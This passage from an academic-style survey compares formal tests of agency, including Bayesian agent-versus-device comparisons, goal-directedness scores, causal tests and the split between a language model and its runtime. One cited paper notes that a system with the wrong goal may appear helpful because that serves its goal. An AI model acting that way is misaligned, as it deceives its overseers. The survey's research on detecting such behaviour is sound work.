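To compare the two kinds of description, we take every device under consideration, find the probability it gives to the observed behaviour, and average these probabilities, weighting each device by how plausible it was beforehand. Call the result M_d. The same average over possible goals is M_g. If we start with no preference between the two kinds, Bayes' rule gives

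P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

If we start out favouring one description, we multiply the prior odds by M_g/M_d. Suppose the agent description gives each of ten moves a probability of 0.9 and the device description gives each 0.5. The ratio is (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357. An observer who began with odds of 1 to 100 that the system was an agent now has odds of 3.57 to 1, a probability of about 0.78. Ten more moves like these would raise the probability above 0.999.

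Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device is a rule that sets the triangle's next step according to its last step and what is directly in front of it. There are 24 combinations of last step and what is in front, and about 280 trillion possible rules. An agent heads for one of the balloons by a shortest route, making mistakes at an unknown rate. The experimenters chose the triangle's path, then calculated whether the device or the agent description fitted it better.

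When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by more than 200 million to one. They also strongly favoured it when the triangle followed the walls, although an onlooker might have said that the triangle wanted to avoid them. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured the agent description by about 940 to one. They rose to about 98,000 to one when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because that balloon was hard to reach by accident, which made up for the detours. When the triangle took a hundred random steps, neither description predicted its movements well, and the probability that the triangle was a device was 0.92.

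In another trial, the triangle headed towards one balloon but, before reaching it, turned towards another. The device description fits this path better by about a trillion to one if an agent must keep the same goal throughout, but the agent description fits better by about 700 trillion to one if agents may occasionally change goals. The verdict therefore depended only on which kinds of agent the observer considered.

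### Reading beliefs into internal states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, check whether we can consistently interpret a system's internal states as beliefs and its outputs as the best actions given those beliefs. Their test uses internal states as well as behaviour, and it doesn't compare predictions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the system receives only clues to the true state of affairs.

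Their system is a machine whose internal state m changes with each input i, and whose output ω(m) depends only on the state. An interpretation map, ψ, assigns to each internal state a set of probabilities for the hidden facts, which we read as the machine's belief. The interpretation has to meet two conditions. The consistency condition is that the machine's states change as Bayes' rule requires. If input i takes the machine from m to m′, then

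ψ(h′ | m′) = P(h′, i | m) / P(i | m)

The right-hand side is the probability that the hidden facts are now h′, given the old belief, the machine's last action and the new input. The optimality condition is

ω(m) = π*(ψ(m))

where π* is the policy that earns the most reward on average for each possible belief. Biehl and Virgo call the machine and its interpretation together an agent.

They illustrate this with a machine based on a problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. Its internal state is a number between 0 and 1. When that number is 0.5, the machine outputs 2. If the next input is 1, a fixed rule sets the new number to 9/5 − 72/(5m + 60), which is 0.648. Nothing about this looks like a belief. But suppose we read the number as the probability that something hidden is in position 1 and not position 2. In Sondik's problem, output 2 changes this probability from 0.5 to 0.45, and input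 1 then has a probability of 0.9 in position 1 and 0.4 in position 2. Bayes' rule gives

(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648

The machine passes, even though it never observes the rewards, because its arithmetic agrees with Bayes' rule for every state and input and its outputs match Sondik's optimal policy.

The beliefs have to be consistent but needn't be true. If someone connected the machine to surroundings nothing like Sondik's problem, its actions would still be the best according to its own model. The definition also requires exact updating by Bayes' rule. Most real programs only approximate this, so they don't meet the definition.

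### The moves and the search log

We can apply both tests to a search program twice, once to its moves and once to the log of branches it chose to examine. The moves of a strong chess program are easy to classify, because we can predict them fairly well by assuming that the program wants to win, while a device description that predicted them equally well might have to reproduce most of the program.

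When the log is the behaviour to be explained, the system is the part of the program that selects computations, and the rest of the search is its environment. Whether the system counts as an agent depends on this boundary. The candidate goal is to find a better final move with as little computation as possible. A fixed-order search is clearly a device by this standard, because the rule "take the next branch on the list" predicts every entry in its log.

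UCT, the bandit rule for choosing simulations, is also better explained as a device than as an agent. Its one-line formula predicts each choice exactly, whereas its goal predicts them less well, because UCT neglects moves that look weak. If the goal gave each of ten choices a probability of 0.6, the full set of choices would be about 165 times as likely under the formula as under the goal. A program can therefore count as an agent when judged by the moves it plays, even if the log of its simulations is better explained by a device.

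The value-of-information search that Hay and colleagues built is more like the thermostat, because a description of its mechanism that includes its formula for the value of a simulation nearly states its goal. A large neural network trained to choose computations might be the clearest case for agency, since describing its goal could take far less space than listing its weights.

One advantage of logs over moves as evidence is that they are longer. If one description gives each choice a probability 1% higher than another does, it makes a sequence of 1,000 choices about 21,000 times as probable, so moderate differences in prior odds hardly matter. Logs recorded at different prices for computing time are better still, because we can predict from a goal how the choices will change with the price, which we can't do from a rule fitted at a single price.

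Surprisingly, a very simple program can meet Biehl and Virgo's conditions. In the earlier problem, an option's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, and the best policy is to simulate until successes and failures differ by two. A program can carry out this policy with a single counter that rises by one after a success and falls by one after a failure. We can read a count of d as a belief that the odds in favour of the higher rate are 2ᵈ to 1. A success doubles those odds, as Bayes' rule requires, and the program stops at 2 or −2, as the optimal policy requires. Biehl and Virgo's version also discounts later rewards, but a slight discount doesn't change the best policy here.

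The counter therefore qualifies as an agent towards its computations, although it contains no probabilities and no estimate of a simulation's value. The strict reading of the argument from choosing computations would exclude it. Dennett's remarks about the thermostat also apply to it, since the same counter could keep score in a game that ends when one player leads by two. Biehl and Virgo also note that even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation that includes actions, though these actions "remain confined to the interpretation".

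### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score. They take a goal and consider models of a system that pursues it with every possible degree of reliability, each model being otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the best of these models predicts the system's decisions than chance does. For one decision D with n options, it is

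max_π E[ln π(D) − ln(1/n)]

where π ranges over the models and E averages over what the system actually does. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always does so scores the maximum, 0.69. So does a mouse that always avoids the cheese, because a system that consistently fails is as unlikely to be doing so by accident.

In a small simulated world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues found that the score for reaching a target area fell as they enlarged the area. A larger area was easier to reach by chance, so reaching it was weaker evidence of a goal. The score is always zero for a goal that the system's decisions can't affect.

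This last property separates a match from an analysis. If nobody will play the move that a chess program recommends, its choice of computations scores zero for goal-directedness towards winning, however skilful the choice. It can still score highly for goal-directedness towards improving the recommendation. During a match, both scores can be positive. A theorem of MacDermott and colleagues implies that if the computations affect the result only through the move they lead to and the time they use, the choice of computations is at least as goal-directed towards the combination of position, move and clock as towards the result. A log that gives strong evidence that the program aims to win must therefore give at least as much evidence of this nearer aim, but strong evidence of the nearer aim need not be strong evidence that the program aims to win.

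### The observer's contribution

Dennett holds that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it works is an objective fact. Robert Nozick objected by imagining Martians who could predict people particle by particle, and who would need the stance for us no more than an engineer needs it for a thermostat. Agency would then seem to depend on who is observing. Dennett replies that the Martians could predict a stockbroker's exact finger movements as he orders 500 shares, but would miss the fact that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

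The reply shows that the pattern exists for any observer, but not that the agent description is the best one for every observer. Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is subjective. It depends on prior knowledge, as with the triangle that changed goals, and on how the observer counts computation. If we penalise descriptions only for their length, we can turn any agent description into a device description by adding a planner of fixed length, so the agent description's advantage can never exceed that length. If we also penalise devices for long calculations but don't penalise agents for planning, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty on the length of a goal to compensate, so whether a system counts as an agent can depend heavily on how we set the penalties.

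*Meaning and Agency* (Demski, 2023) defines agency relative to an observer. Alice regards Bob as an agent with a certain goal if she would make the same choice as Bob once she knew his choice and adopted that goal. For example, a passenger who wanted to reach the airport but didn't know the way would take whatever turning the friend driving her takes, so she regards the friend as an agent trying to get there. This definition avoids a difficulty with Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation, which compares the drive with one in which the friend turns at random. Constructing that comparison requires removing the friend's purpose from our picture of the world, and Demski suspects that we would already need a way to detect agents to do this.

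He expected such judgements to at least rank agents consistently, but a reader found a counterexample. Alice (names added) has to guess a coin toss. Yan guesses correctly three times in four and Zoe 99 times in 100, while Xavier reveals only whether Zoe is wrong. Alice would follow Zoe over Yan and Yan over Xavier, but she would abandon Zoe's guess if Xavier told her it was wrong.

### Incompetent agents

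Demski's definition also has trouble recognising agents that are less capable than the observer. If Alice is better at chess than Bob, she won't copy his moves, so she won't recognise him as an agent. One reader objected that children are agents even when adults do everything better. Demski replies that children often surprise us in pursuit of their own goals, and that we can detect weaker agents by judging them from the viewpoint of an observer with less time or information. Another reader suggested looking at finer-grained actions, because a child may be clumsy at picking up a toy, but an adult who had to specify every joint angle would do worse.

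The same objection applies to any test that identifies agency with success, since a bad enough agent is hard to tell from a device. Allowing for mistakes helps, as it did with the triangle's 66-step journey, but the evidence for a goal still shrinks as behaviour becomes more random. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes comparing a system's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its own abilities, on a scale from 0 for random performance to 1 for full use. Suppose random play earns 10 points, a system's abilities would let it earn 50, and it actually earns 40. It has gained 30 of the 40 points its abilities could add to random play, so it scores 0.75, even if a perfect player would earn 100. A model that is poor at measuring blocks will not build the tallest tower from them, but it can be fully goal-directed if it does its best with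 the measurements it has.

This reply is convincing as long as we can measure a system's abilities separately from the performance we are trying to explain. If we infer them from that performance, we can attribute every failure to a lack of ability, and every system counts as doing its best. For a stone, performance and potential both equal chance, so the score is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

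### Trivial goals

Dennett himself raised another objection, that the lectern in his lecture room behaved exactly like a rational agent that believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. His answer is that this description gave him no new predictive power, because he already knew the lectern would stay put and had made up the beliefs and desires to fit.

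McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, describe a system's supposed beliefs and goal by a single imaginary environment in which success may or may not occur. The supposed goal is to maximise the probability of succeeding at least once. They state, with proofs in the companion paper *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), that every deterministic behaviour is the only optimal one for some such environment, because one can always imagine an environment in which any departure from that behaviour would permanently ruin the system's chances. Being optimal for some goal therefore does not distinguish agents from anything else, and McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge to tests like that of Orseau and colleagues.

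Their work also shows that we cannot always attribute beliefs to a system before we attribute goals to it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a system has already succeeded, but it does not know whether it has. One action would produce another success if it has already succeeded, and a different action would produce its first success if it has not. If only one success matters, the system should take the latter action. We can then describe it as believing that it has not succeeded, although a neutral observer with the same information would think that it probably had.

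Researchers usually deal with trivial goals by penalising them or ruling them out. Orseau and colleagues can give less prior weight to longer descriptions, so a goal that merely lists the system's behaviour gains little over a device description that does the same. MacDermott and colleagues measure goals about the system's surroundings and leave out its own actions, since every deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed towards doing what it does. For the same reason, they think scoring a language model on the text it outputs would tell us little. Similarly, the goal of examining exactly the branches a search log records, in that order, fits any log perfectly, so we should score the search's choices by their effect on the final decision. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to favour a natural goal over a contrived one, and suspect that the answer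 lies in limits on the system's memory or computing power.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) see a more fundamental problem in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. Wanting to win a tennis match and wanting to win it by a certain margin may produce the same shots, and no measure can distinguish such goals until somebody specifies them precisely. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. This is compatible with Dennett's view that the fit itself is a fact. MacDermott and colleagues also treat their score as a measure of the evidence the chosen variables provide, so a low score may only mean that we measured the wrong variables.

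Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical that looking inside a system would reveal its goals. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that networks can realise the same goal in too many ways for its traces to be recognisable. The experiment is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because it used only raw weights and a different kind of classifier might have succeeded, as they partly concede. Other researchers look for goals in a network's activity while it runs.

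### Prediction in new circumstances

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* that predictability doesn't explain enough. Arguments about AI risk often assume that a system will behave in new ways after deployment because it is an agent with the wrong goal. If "agent" only means that the intentional stance predicts the system's behaviour, we still need to know why the stance should keep working. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score has a similar limit, because it covers only the circumstances in which they measure it. They suggest that changing those circumstances could distinguish a real goal from one that merely happened to fit the system's behaviour.

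*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that the intentional stance is often helpful when applied to language models, but argues that their beliefs are less stable and depend more on context than those of people or animals. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a system with the wrong goal may appear helpful because doing so serves that goal, so as systems grow more capable, success on tasks becomes weaker evidence that they have the right goal.

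Some researchers want a measure that regulators can use without settling what a goal is. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose scoring AI systems on five observable dimensions, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists as purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. To assess purpose, evaluators check whether a goal stays stable when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to divert the system. The lowest level is for systems with no representation of a goal and purely reactive behaviour. This description makes one claim about a system's internals and another about its behaviour, and one can be true without the other. AlphaGo's policy network only reacts to the current position, yet the goal of winning predicts its moves better than any short list of reactions.

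## Where an agent begins and ends

Whether a chess engine counts as an agent can depend on whether we look at its moves or at its choice of simulations. We could describe an engine that chooses its own computations as one agent that plays chess, as a small agent controlling a much larger calculator, or as a calculator with no agent in it. All three descriptions fit the same code, so we need a reason beyond the code to prefer one of them.

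### Four conditions

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), start from the way people ordinarily use the word "agent". They describe an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, within an environment. They derive three conditions from this, which Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, restate as four:

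1. Individuality: a boundary separates the system from its surroundings.
2. Source of action: the system's actions originate in the system itself.
3. Goal: the system has goals or norms that regulate how it interacts with its environment.
4. Adaptivity: the system selects its outputs in response to its inputs, in pursuit of its goal.

A bacterium that swims towards food meets all four conditions. It builds and repairs its own membrane, it moves by turning its own flagella, and it changes direction in ways that help keep it alive. A tremor caused by Parkinson's disease comes from the person's own body but serves no goal, so it isn't an action. When a mother cat pulls her kitten closer to warm it, the kitten benefits, but the mother is the source of the action.

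The source of an action need not supply the energy for it. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it, and someone who dives off a cliff falls in much the same way as someone who slips. Barandiaran and colleagues count the dive as an action because the diver's own movements changed how the diver and the surroundings affect each other. They call this modulating the coupling between system and environment.

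Their original conditions are stricter than the restatement and require the system to establish its own boundary. If an observer has to draw it, we must explain what makes the observer a distinct individual, which would take another observer, and so on without end. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) repeats this argument. A cell avoids the regress because it keeps rebuilding the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Its goals also come from within, since it falls apart if it fails to do what its survival requires. A system that only optimises a function fixed by somebody else does not qualify.

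A chess engine fails this stricter test because a programmer chose its objective and losing a game does not threaten its existence. The part that chooses computations also fails by itself, because Barandiaran and colleagues require the system as a whole to regulate its behaviour. They regard a central controller with a fixed norm as an external constraint on the system. They do not rule out artificial agents, since they allow that a self-sustaining pattern of habits or brain activity could qualify without being a living organism. *A Matter of Time* (Amahury J., 2026) develops a similar theory that separates agency from self-maintenance and goal-directedness. In this theory, an agent must anticipate events and adjust its interaction with its environment accordingly.

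### Choosing a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that applying each of the four conditions first requires a choice: where to draw the boundary, which causes to consider, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. They call this set of choices a reference frame, and conclude that a system is an agent only relative to such a frame.

A thermostat's boundary might enclose only the box on the wall, or the heater as well. Niels Bohr raised a similar question about a person holding a stick, which can be part of the person for some activities and part of the surroundings for others. The thermostat's goal is no easier to identify. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the description "its goal is to set the temperature to 20 degrees", and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need some principle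 for excluding such goals. We can call a working thermostat adaptive because its output changes when the room cools, or non-adaptive because it always gives the same output at the same temperature.

The same choices arise for a controller whose environment is the program's own memory. For example, the program that counts successes minus failures simulates until the count reaches 2 or −2. If the count is part of the controller, the controller has a memory of past results. But the count is stored in memory, just like the simulation results, so we could equally treat it as part of the environment. The controller is then a rule without memory that reads the count and returns "simulate" or "stop".

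If we list only the rule and the simulations as causes, the rule is the source of the next simulation. If we also list the main program, which calls the rule after every result, the rule looks more like a component that the program operates. We can describe the rule's goal as making a good decision with few simulations or, as with the broken thermostat, as reaching 2 or −2. It adapts in the sense that its output depends on the count, but the rule itself never changes.

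None of the four conditions requires the environment to be outside the machine. In a suitable frame, this controller is an agent whose entire environment is a few numbers in memory, though in another frame it is a lookup table.

Abel and colleagues make a good case that each condition requires a choice, but they also call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim. They acknowledge that their argument is philosophical and that a formal proof is still to come. They leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest we might prefer frames that help us predict or explain a system, as the intentional stance does.

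### A causal test

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose an experiment for finding agents once we have chosen our variables. On their account, an agent would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can block it as well as any plug, but the rock would not change if the pipe were wider.

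Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but the ground is icy. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

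If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30, so it should choose right.

An ordinary causal graph of this situation has one point each for the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A mechanised causal graph adds a second point for each of these, representing the rule that determines it. The extra points are the mouse's rule for choosing, the slipperiness of the ice, and the odds on where the cheese is. To find out whether an arrow runs from one rule to another, we change the first, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the second changes.

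Suppose the cheese is now on the left nine times in ten. The mouse would have a 0.30 chance of getting the cheese by choosing right and a 0.70 chance by choosing left, so a mouse that knows about the change switches to the left. We therefore draw an arrow from the cheese's rule to the mouse's rule. If we instead change the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way three times in four, it should again switch to the left, so we also draw an arrow from the ice's rule to the mouse's rule.

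Further experiments can show that the mouse's goal is the cheese and that its position is only a means to it. If we hand out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, it has no reason to respond to the ice. It still responds to the odds on the cheese when getting the cheese has no later effect. Its response to the odds should disappear if its choice stops affecting where it goes, because adapting then gains it nothing.

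The mouse has to know about each change, so in practice it has to learn over many trials. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies the agents and goals correctly if several assumptions hold, including that every agent always chooses the best available policy. The procedure can go wrong when agents share a goal. For example, it treats a robot and the person it is helping as a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake.

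### When simulations stop being informative

We can run the same experiment on a program that chooses its computations. In the earlier example, one option is worth 0.5 for certain, the other has an unknown success rate, and each simulation subtracts 0.01 from the payoff. Suppose a fault replaces every simulation with the toss of a fair coin. The tosses are unrelated to the uncertain option's success rate, so the best policy is to stop at once and collect 0.5.

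A program that follows the optimal policy for the original problem doesn't do this. It treats heads as a success and tails as a failure, and always runs at least two simulations. Whichever option it then takes is worth 0.5 on average, so it ends up with 0.48 at most. Its rule hasn't responded to the change, so it isn't an agent by the causal test. A designer who knew about the fault would have written a different program. If we include the design process in the graph, the rule does respond, and the program and its designer together count as an agent.

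Another program might calculate the value of each simulation from a stored figure for how reliable simulations are. It would stop simulating as soon as somebody corrected the figure. Whether this shows that the program adapts depends on whether we see the correction as giving the program new information, as when we tell a person that the ice has changed, or as rewriting part of the program.

A program that checks its own simulations is a clearer case. In the original problem, the first two simulations of an option agree two-thirds of the time, because an option that succeeds once probably has a high success rate. Two coin tosses agree only half the time. A program that recorded how often its simulations agreed could therefore work out, after hundreds of problems, that they had become useless, and stop running them. It would have changed its policy without its designer's help, so it would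 pass the test as an agent towards its own computations.

Kenton and colleagues argue similarly that the thermostat is not an agent by itself but is one together with its creation process. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, but designers who knew about the change would have built the thermostat differently. In general, they say the same of a policy learned by trial and error, because the policy is fixed once training ends and only the training process would adapt. The policy that Callaway and colleagues trained to select computations is an example. If its simulations were replaced by coin tosses, it would go on simulating, but training it again under those conditions should produce a policy that stops.

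Including a system's creation process makes sense if we want to explain where its apparent goals come from. But this is too broad as a general test of agency. A bottle cap would pass, because its designer would have made a wider cap for a wider bottle. The cap and its designer form an agent only because the designer is one. To predict how a system will behave after release, we need to know what it will do when circumstances change and nobody redesigns or retrains it.

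Whether a system's policy has changed can depend on how we describe the policy. Suppose a language model stops using a search tool because the tool is returning nonsense. The model's weights have not changed. Its policy has not changed either if we describe it as a rule for responding to everything the model has seen so far, but it has changed if we describe it as a rule for when to use the tool.

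Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on the choice of variables. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer so that it will give correct readings. If the graph includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of the readings, the test identifies the blueprint as the decision and correct readings as the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if we leave out the blueprint, or the goal if we leave out the readings instead.

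Similarly, a graph can show the controller aiming for a good recommendation without including the result of the chess game, but it must include the result to show whether the controller is also aiming to win. Suppose the controller can adapt, and it learns that nobody will play the move it recommends. If it still adjusts its simulations to how informative they are, the recommendation is a goal in its own right, but if it stops simulating, the recommendation was only a means of winning.

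### Contact with the world

Under the causal test, an agent's world can be the memory of a computer. On another view, agency depends on a connection with the outside world. In *Feedback is central to agency*, Flint describes an agent as a device that creates a feedback loop between the world and itself. The agent's behaviour depends on the consequences of its earlier behaviour, in a way that moves the whole system towards a target in many different environments.

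He illustrates this with self-driving cars. One car follows a fixed list of turns along a known route. It has no feedback loop, so it works only if nothing gets in the way. A better car has sensors and moves slightly left whenever another vehicle comes too close on the right. A more advanced car simulates many plans for the next few seconds, follows the best one, observes what happens, and plans again. It has two nested feedback loops. The inner loop is the search, which adjusts a plan until it is good enough, and the outer loop runs through the road and the other traffic.

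A tree has only the outer loop, as far as anyone knows. It grows less where something blocks the light, and its roots adapt when its source of water moves. A route finder that only displays routes has only the inner loop, as does a controller that chooses simulations for a chess engine analysing a finished game. The controller reads a result, selects the next simulation and reads another result, all within the machine. Flint calls the inner search "an adaptive system in its own right", which gives some support to describing it as a small agent inside a larger calculator.

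A thermostat would lose its outer loop if someone moved its computation to a website where a visitor typed in the room's temperature and the page displayed "heater on" or "heater off". The website would do the same computation as the device on the wall, but it would not look like an agent. The device looks like one because its input comes from the room and its output changes the room. If the visitor always set the heater to match the display and then entered the new temperature, the loop would be complete again, with the visitor as part of it, even though the website's code had not changed.

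This supports Flint's view that the computation alone cannot settle whether a system is an agent. But his test and the causal test give different results for the thermostat. It passes Flint's test, which requires behaviour that responds to its consequences, because its output depends on the temperature that its earlier outputs produced. It fails the causal test, which also requires the rule for responding to change, because it would keep the same rule if the heater began to cool the room. The website fails the causal test for the same reason.

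By contrast, the program that checked its own simulations can revise its rule but may have no effect on anything outside the machine. If agency requires contact with the world, it isn't an agent, however well it adapts.

### The model and the software around it

Where an agent begins and ends is a practical question for language models that use tools. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) divides such a system into a predictive core, which is the language model that produces text, and a runtime, which is ordinary software that turns some of this text into action. The runtime assembles the model's input, stores its memory, runs the tools it calls and enforces limits on what it may do. The name "Cartesian" comes from Descartes' separation of mind and body, although the paper makes no claim about minds.

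Suppose a user asks such a system to find a cheap flight. The runtime sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model writes a search query in an agreed format, and the runtime detects it, runs the search and adds the results to the model's text. This repeats until a stopping condition is met. If that condition is in the runtime, the model selects the searches but the runtime determines when to stop. If the model determines how long to reason within a limit set by developers, the model and the developers share the choice of when to stop.

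The model alone resembles the thermostat on the website, because it produces a description of an action that something else has to carry out. The feedback loop belongs to the model and runtime together. The same model can work reliably with one runtime and poorly with another. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* reports that seemingly superficial changes to the format of prompts or stored memories can alter a model's behaviour. A test of the model alone may therefore be a poor guide to what the combined system will do.

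In a brain, by contrast, the parts that predict are not functionally separate from those that control muscles, store memories and process the senses. Prediction developed there to improve control, whereas language models learn to predict text first and acquire control later. The paper uses this comparison to explain a difference in design, not to argue that artificial agents need to resemble brains.

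The division of labour between model and runtime can also shift without any visible change in the software. When developers train a model on the results of long sequences of tool use, it can learn when to stop, which tool to try next, and how to recover from an error. Rules in the runtime may previously have covered these things. The model still sends text to the same interface, but it now makes more of the decisions, so the interface may no longer mark where the work is divided. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that this shift will continue because it makes systems more robust, though it also leaves fewer points where people can control them from outside.

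### Relative but not arbitrary

If agency depends on a frame, choosing a different frame may change whether a system counts as an agent, but this need not make agency arbitrary. Many other things depend on a frame, including speed. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, but anyone who uses the same frame will measure the same speed.

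Some boundaries also suit a system better than others. The molecules of a chair are bound to each other much more strongly than to the floor, so it makes sense to treat the chair as a separate object. A language model and its runtime exchange only text, while a vast amount of computation takes place inside the model. This is a good reason to draw a boundary between them, whatever we call the two sides.

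Frames also differ in how well they predict the effects of a change. Kenton and colleagues consider a learning system in which a critic rates each action by its predicted reward and an actor takes the action with the highest rating. Their test identifies both as agents. The actor aims for a high rating and the critic for accurate ratings, so neither aims for the reward itself. Yet the whole system clearly pursues the reward. A graph that leaves out the critic contains a single agent, whose goal is the reward.

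*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) explains why the less detailed graph is legitimate. It counts a simple model as a valid summary of a detailed one if both make the same predictions about every change that the simple model can represent. It proves that the single-agent model of the actor and critic meets this standard. A chess engine could have a similar structure, with a controller that improves the ratings of moves and another part that plays the highest-rated move. The whole engine could aim at winning even if neither part did.

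The same standard can also show that a group isn't an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. Compared with a baseline that predicted no change, this reduced the error by 88.6% when each country adopted the median vote, and by 95% under a system that charges voters for the effect of their votes on others. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, it made the predictions 9.3% worse. That failure may partly reflect the difficulty of fitting the model to random outcomes, but the other two results show that calling a country an agent can be a useful and testable claim.

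Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a limit on what redrawing boundaries can achieve. They call an agent non-trivial if its behaviour changes in response to changes in the rules that govern other things. This excludes systems that count as agents only because every outcome satisfies their supposed goal equally. If none of a system's parts would ever change its rule in response to such a change, grouping the parts can't create a non-trivial agent, as long as the grouped description preserves all the differences between the inputs. So drawing a boundary around a fixed controller, its simulator and the rule that selects the final move would not give us a non-trivial agent. To find one, we would have to include something that adapts, such as the training process or the designer.

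We can therefore choose between the three descriptions of a chess engine by changing something and checking which description predicts what the engine does. Suppose we make a draw worth as much as a win. If the engine begins to examine and play safer lines, the description of one agent with a goal has predicted both changes. Now suppose we replace the results of its simulations with coin tosses. If the engine works out that the simulations are useless and stops running them, it fits the description of a small agent steering a calculator. If it keeps simulating as before, the description of a calculator with no agent in it predicts better, even if the same engine adapted perfectly to the new value of a draw.

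## Whether agent-like behaviour requires planning inside

We may be able to predict a chess engine's moves from its goal without knowing how it finds them. Suppose someone recorded what a planner would do in every situation it could face and stored the answers in a table. A program that only looked up the current situation in the table would make the same moves as the planner. It would pass any test based on its moves without making predictions, comparing options or choosing computations.

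Such a table would usually be too big to build. If a system receives one binary observation at each step, a table covering the first 20 steps needs about two million rows, and one covering the first 100 needs about 2.5 × 10³⁰. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* says that an infinite table could imitate an agent perfectly, but that real machine-learning models have limited memory. Planning therefore isn't logically necessary for agent-like behaviour, but it could still be necessary in practice, if anything that behaves like an agent and could really exist must either contain a planner or come from one.

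### Garrabrant's conjecture

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the foundations of agency, asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* credits his short post with raising the question within the field. He conjectured, in the longer version, that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be some agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention. He suggested that the architecture might consist of a world model, a goal, and a search for an output that the model predicts will lead to the goal.

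The table is not a direct counterexample, because someone has to fill it in. If the only practical way to do that is to run a planner and record its answers, the table's causal history includes a planner.

The clause about our attention deals with a program that prints every possible table. Ten steps of binary observations give 2,046 rows, and if each row holds one of two actions, there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ possible tables. A short program with no planner in it could in principle print them all, and one of them would make all the right choices. But specifying which one takes 2,046 bits, exactly as many as writing the table out row by row. Whoever picks out the good table therefore has to do all the work that the printing program avoided.

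Garrabrant compared his conjecture to the claim that correlation does imply causation. That claim is roughly true if we allow enough kinds of causal connection. When two things vary together, one may cause the other, something else may cause both, or we may have selected our cases in a way that makes the two correlate.

He doubted that anyone could define the terms so that the conjecture is true, useful and faithful to the original question. Defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce would make the conjecture true but trivial.

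Evolution is a difficult case for the clause about causal history. The digger wasp *Sphex* is known for repeating the same routine in response to the same stimulus. The routine serves the wasp well in its usual surroundings, but nothing in the wasp seems to plan it, and no planner designed the wasp. The conjecture holds here only if the wasp's behaviour isn't agent-like or natural selection has an agent-like architecture.

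One could argue that natural selection searched for the routine by trying variants on ancestral wasps in the real world instead of in a model. The conjecture is almost certain to be true if a "world model" can be anything that carries information about the surroundings and "search" can be any process that gains information about outcomes. But these definitions no longer require anything to predict a consequence before it happens, which is what distinguished planning. Garrabrant wanted a definition broad enough to include evolution. He also suspected that evolution can't produce much more than wasp-like behaviour unless it first produces an organism that does its own optimising.

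In the comments on Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Flint describes a case between evolution and planning. A computer sends out simple robots each day to collect a resource, then builds more robots like the ones that collected the most. This works slowly, and it is hard to locate a world model or any planning in it. To speed it up, the computer could use recordings of the robots to train a predictor of how well any robot's policy will do, then search for a policy with a high predicted score. The system now has a clear world model and planner, added only to make the same process faster. Flint suspects that this design is just one of several ways to turn information into action.

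### Attempts at a precise statement

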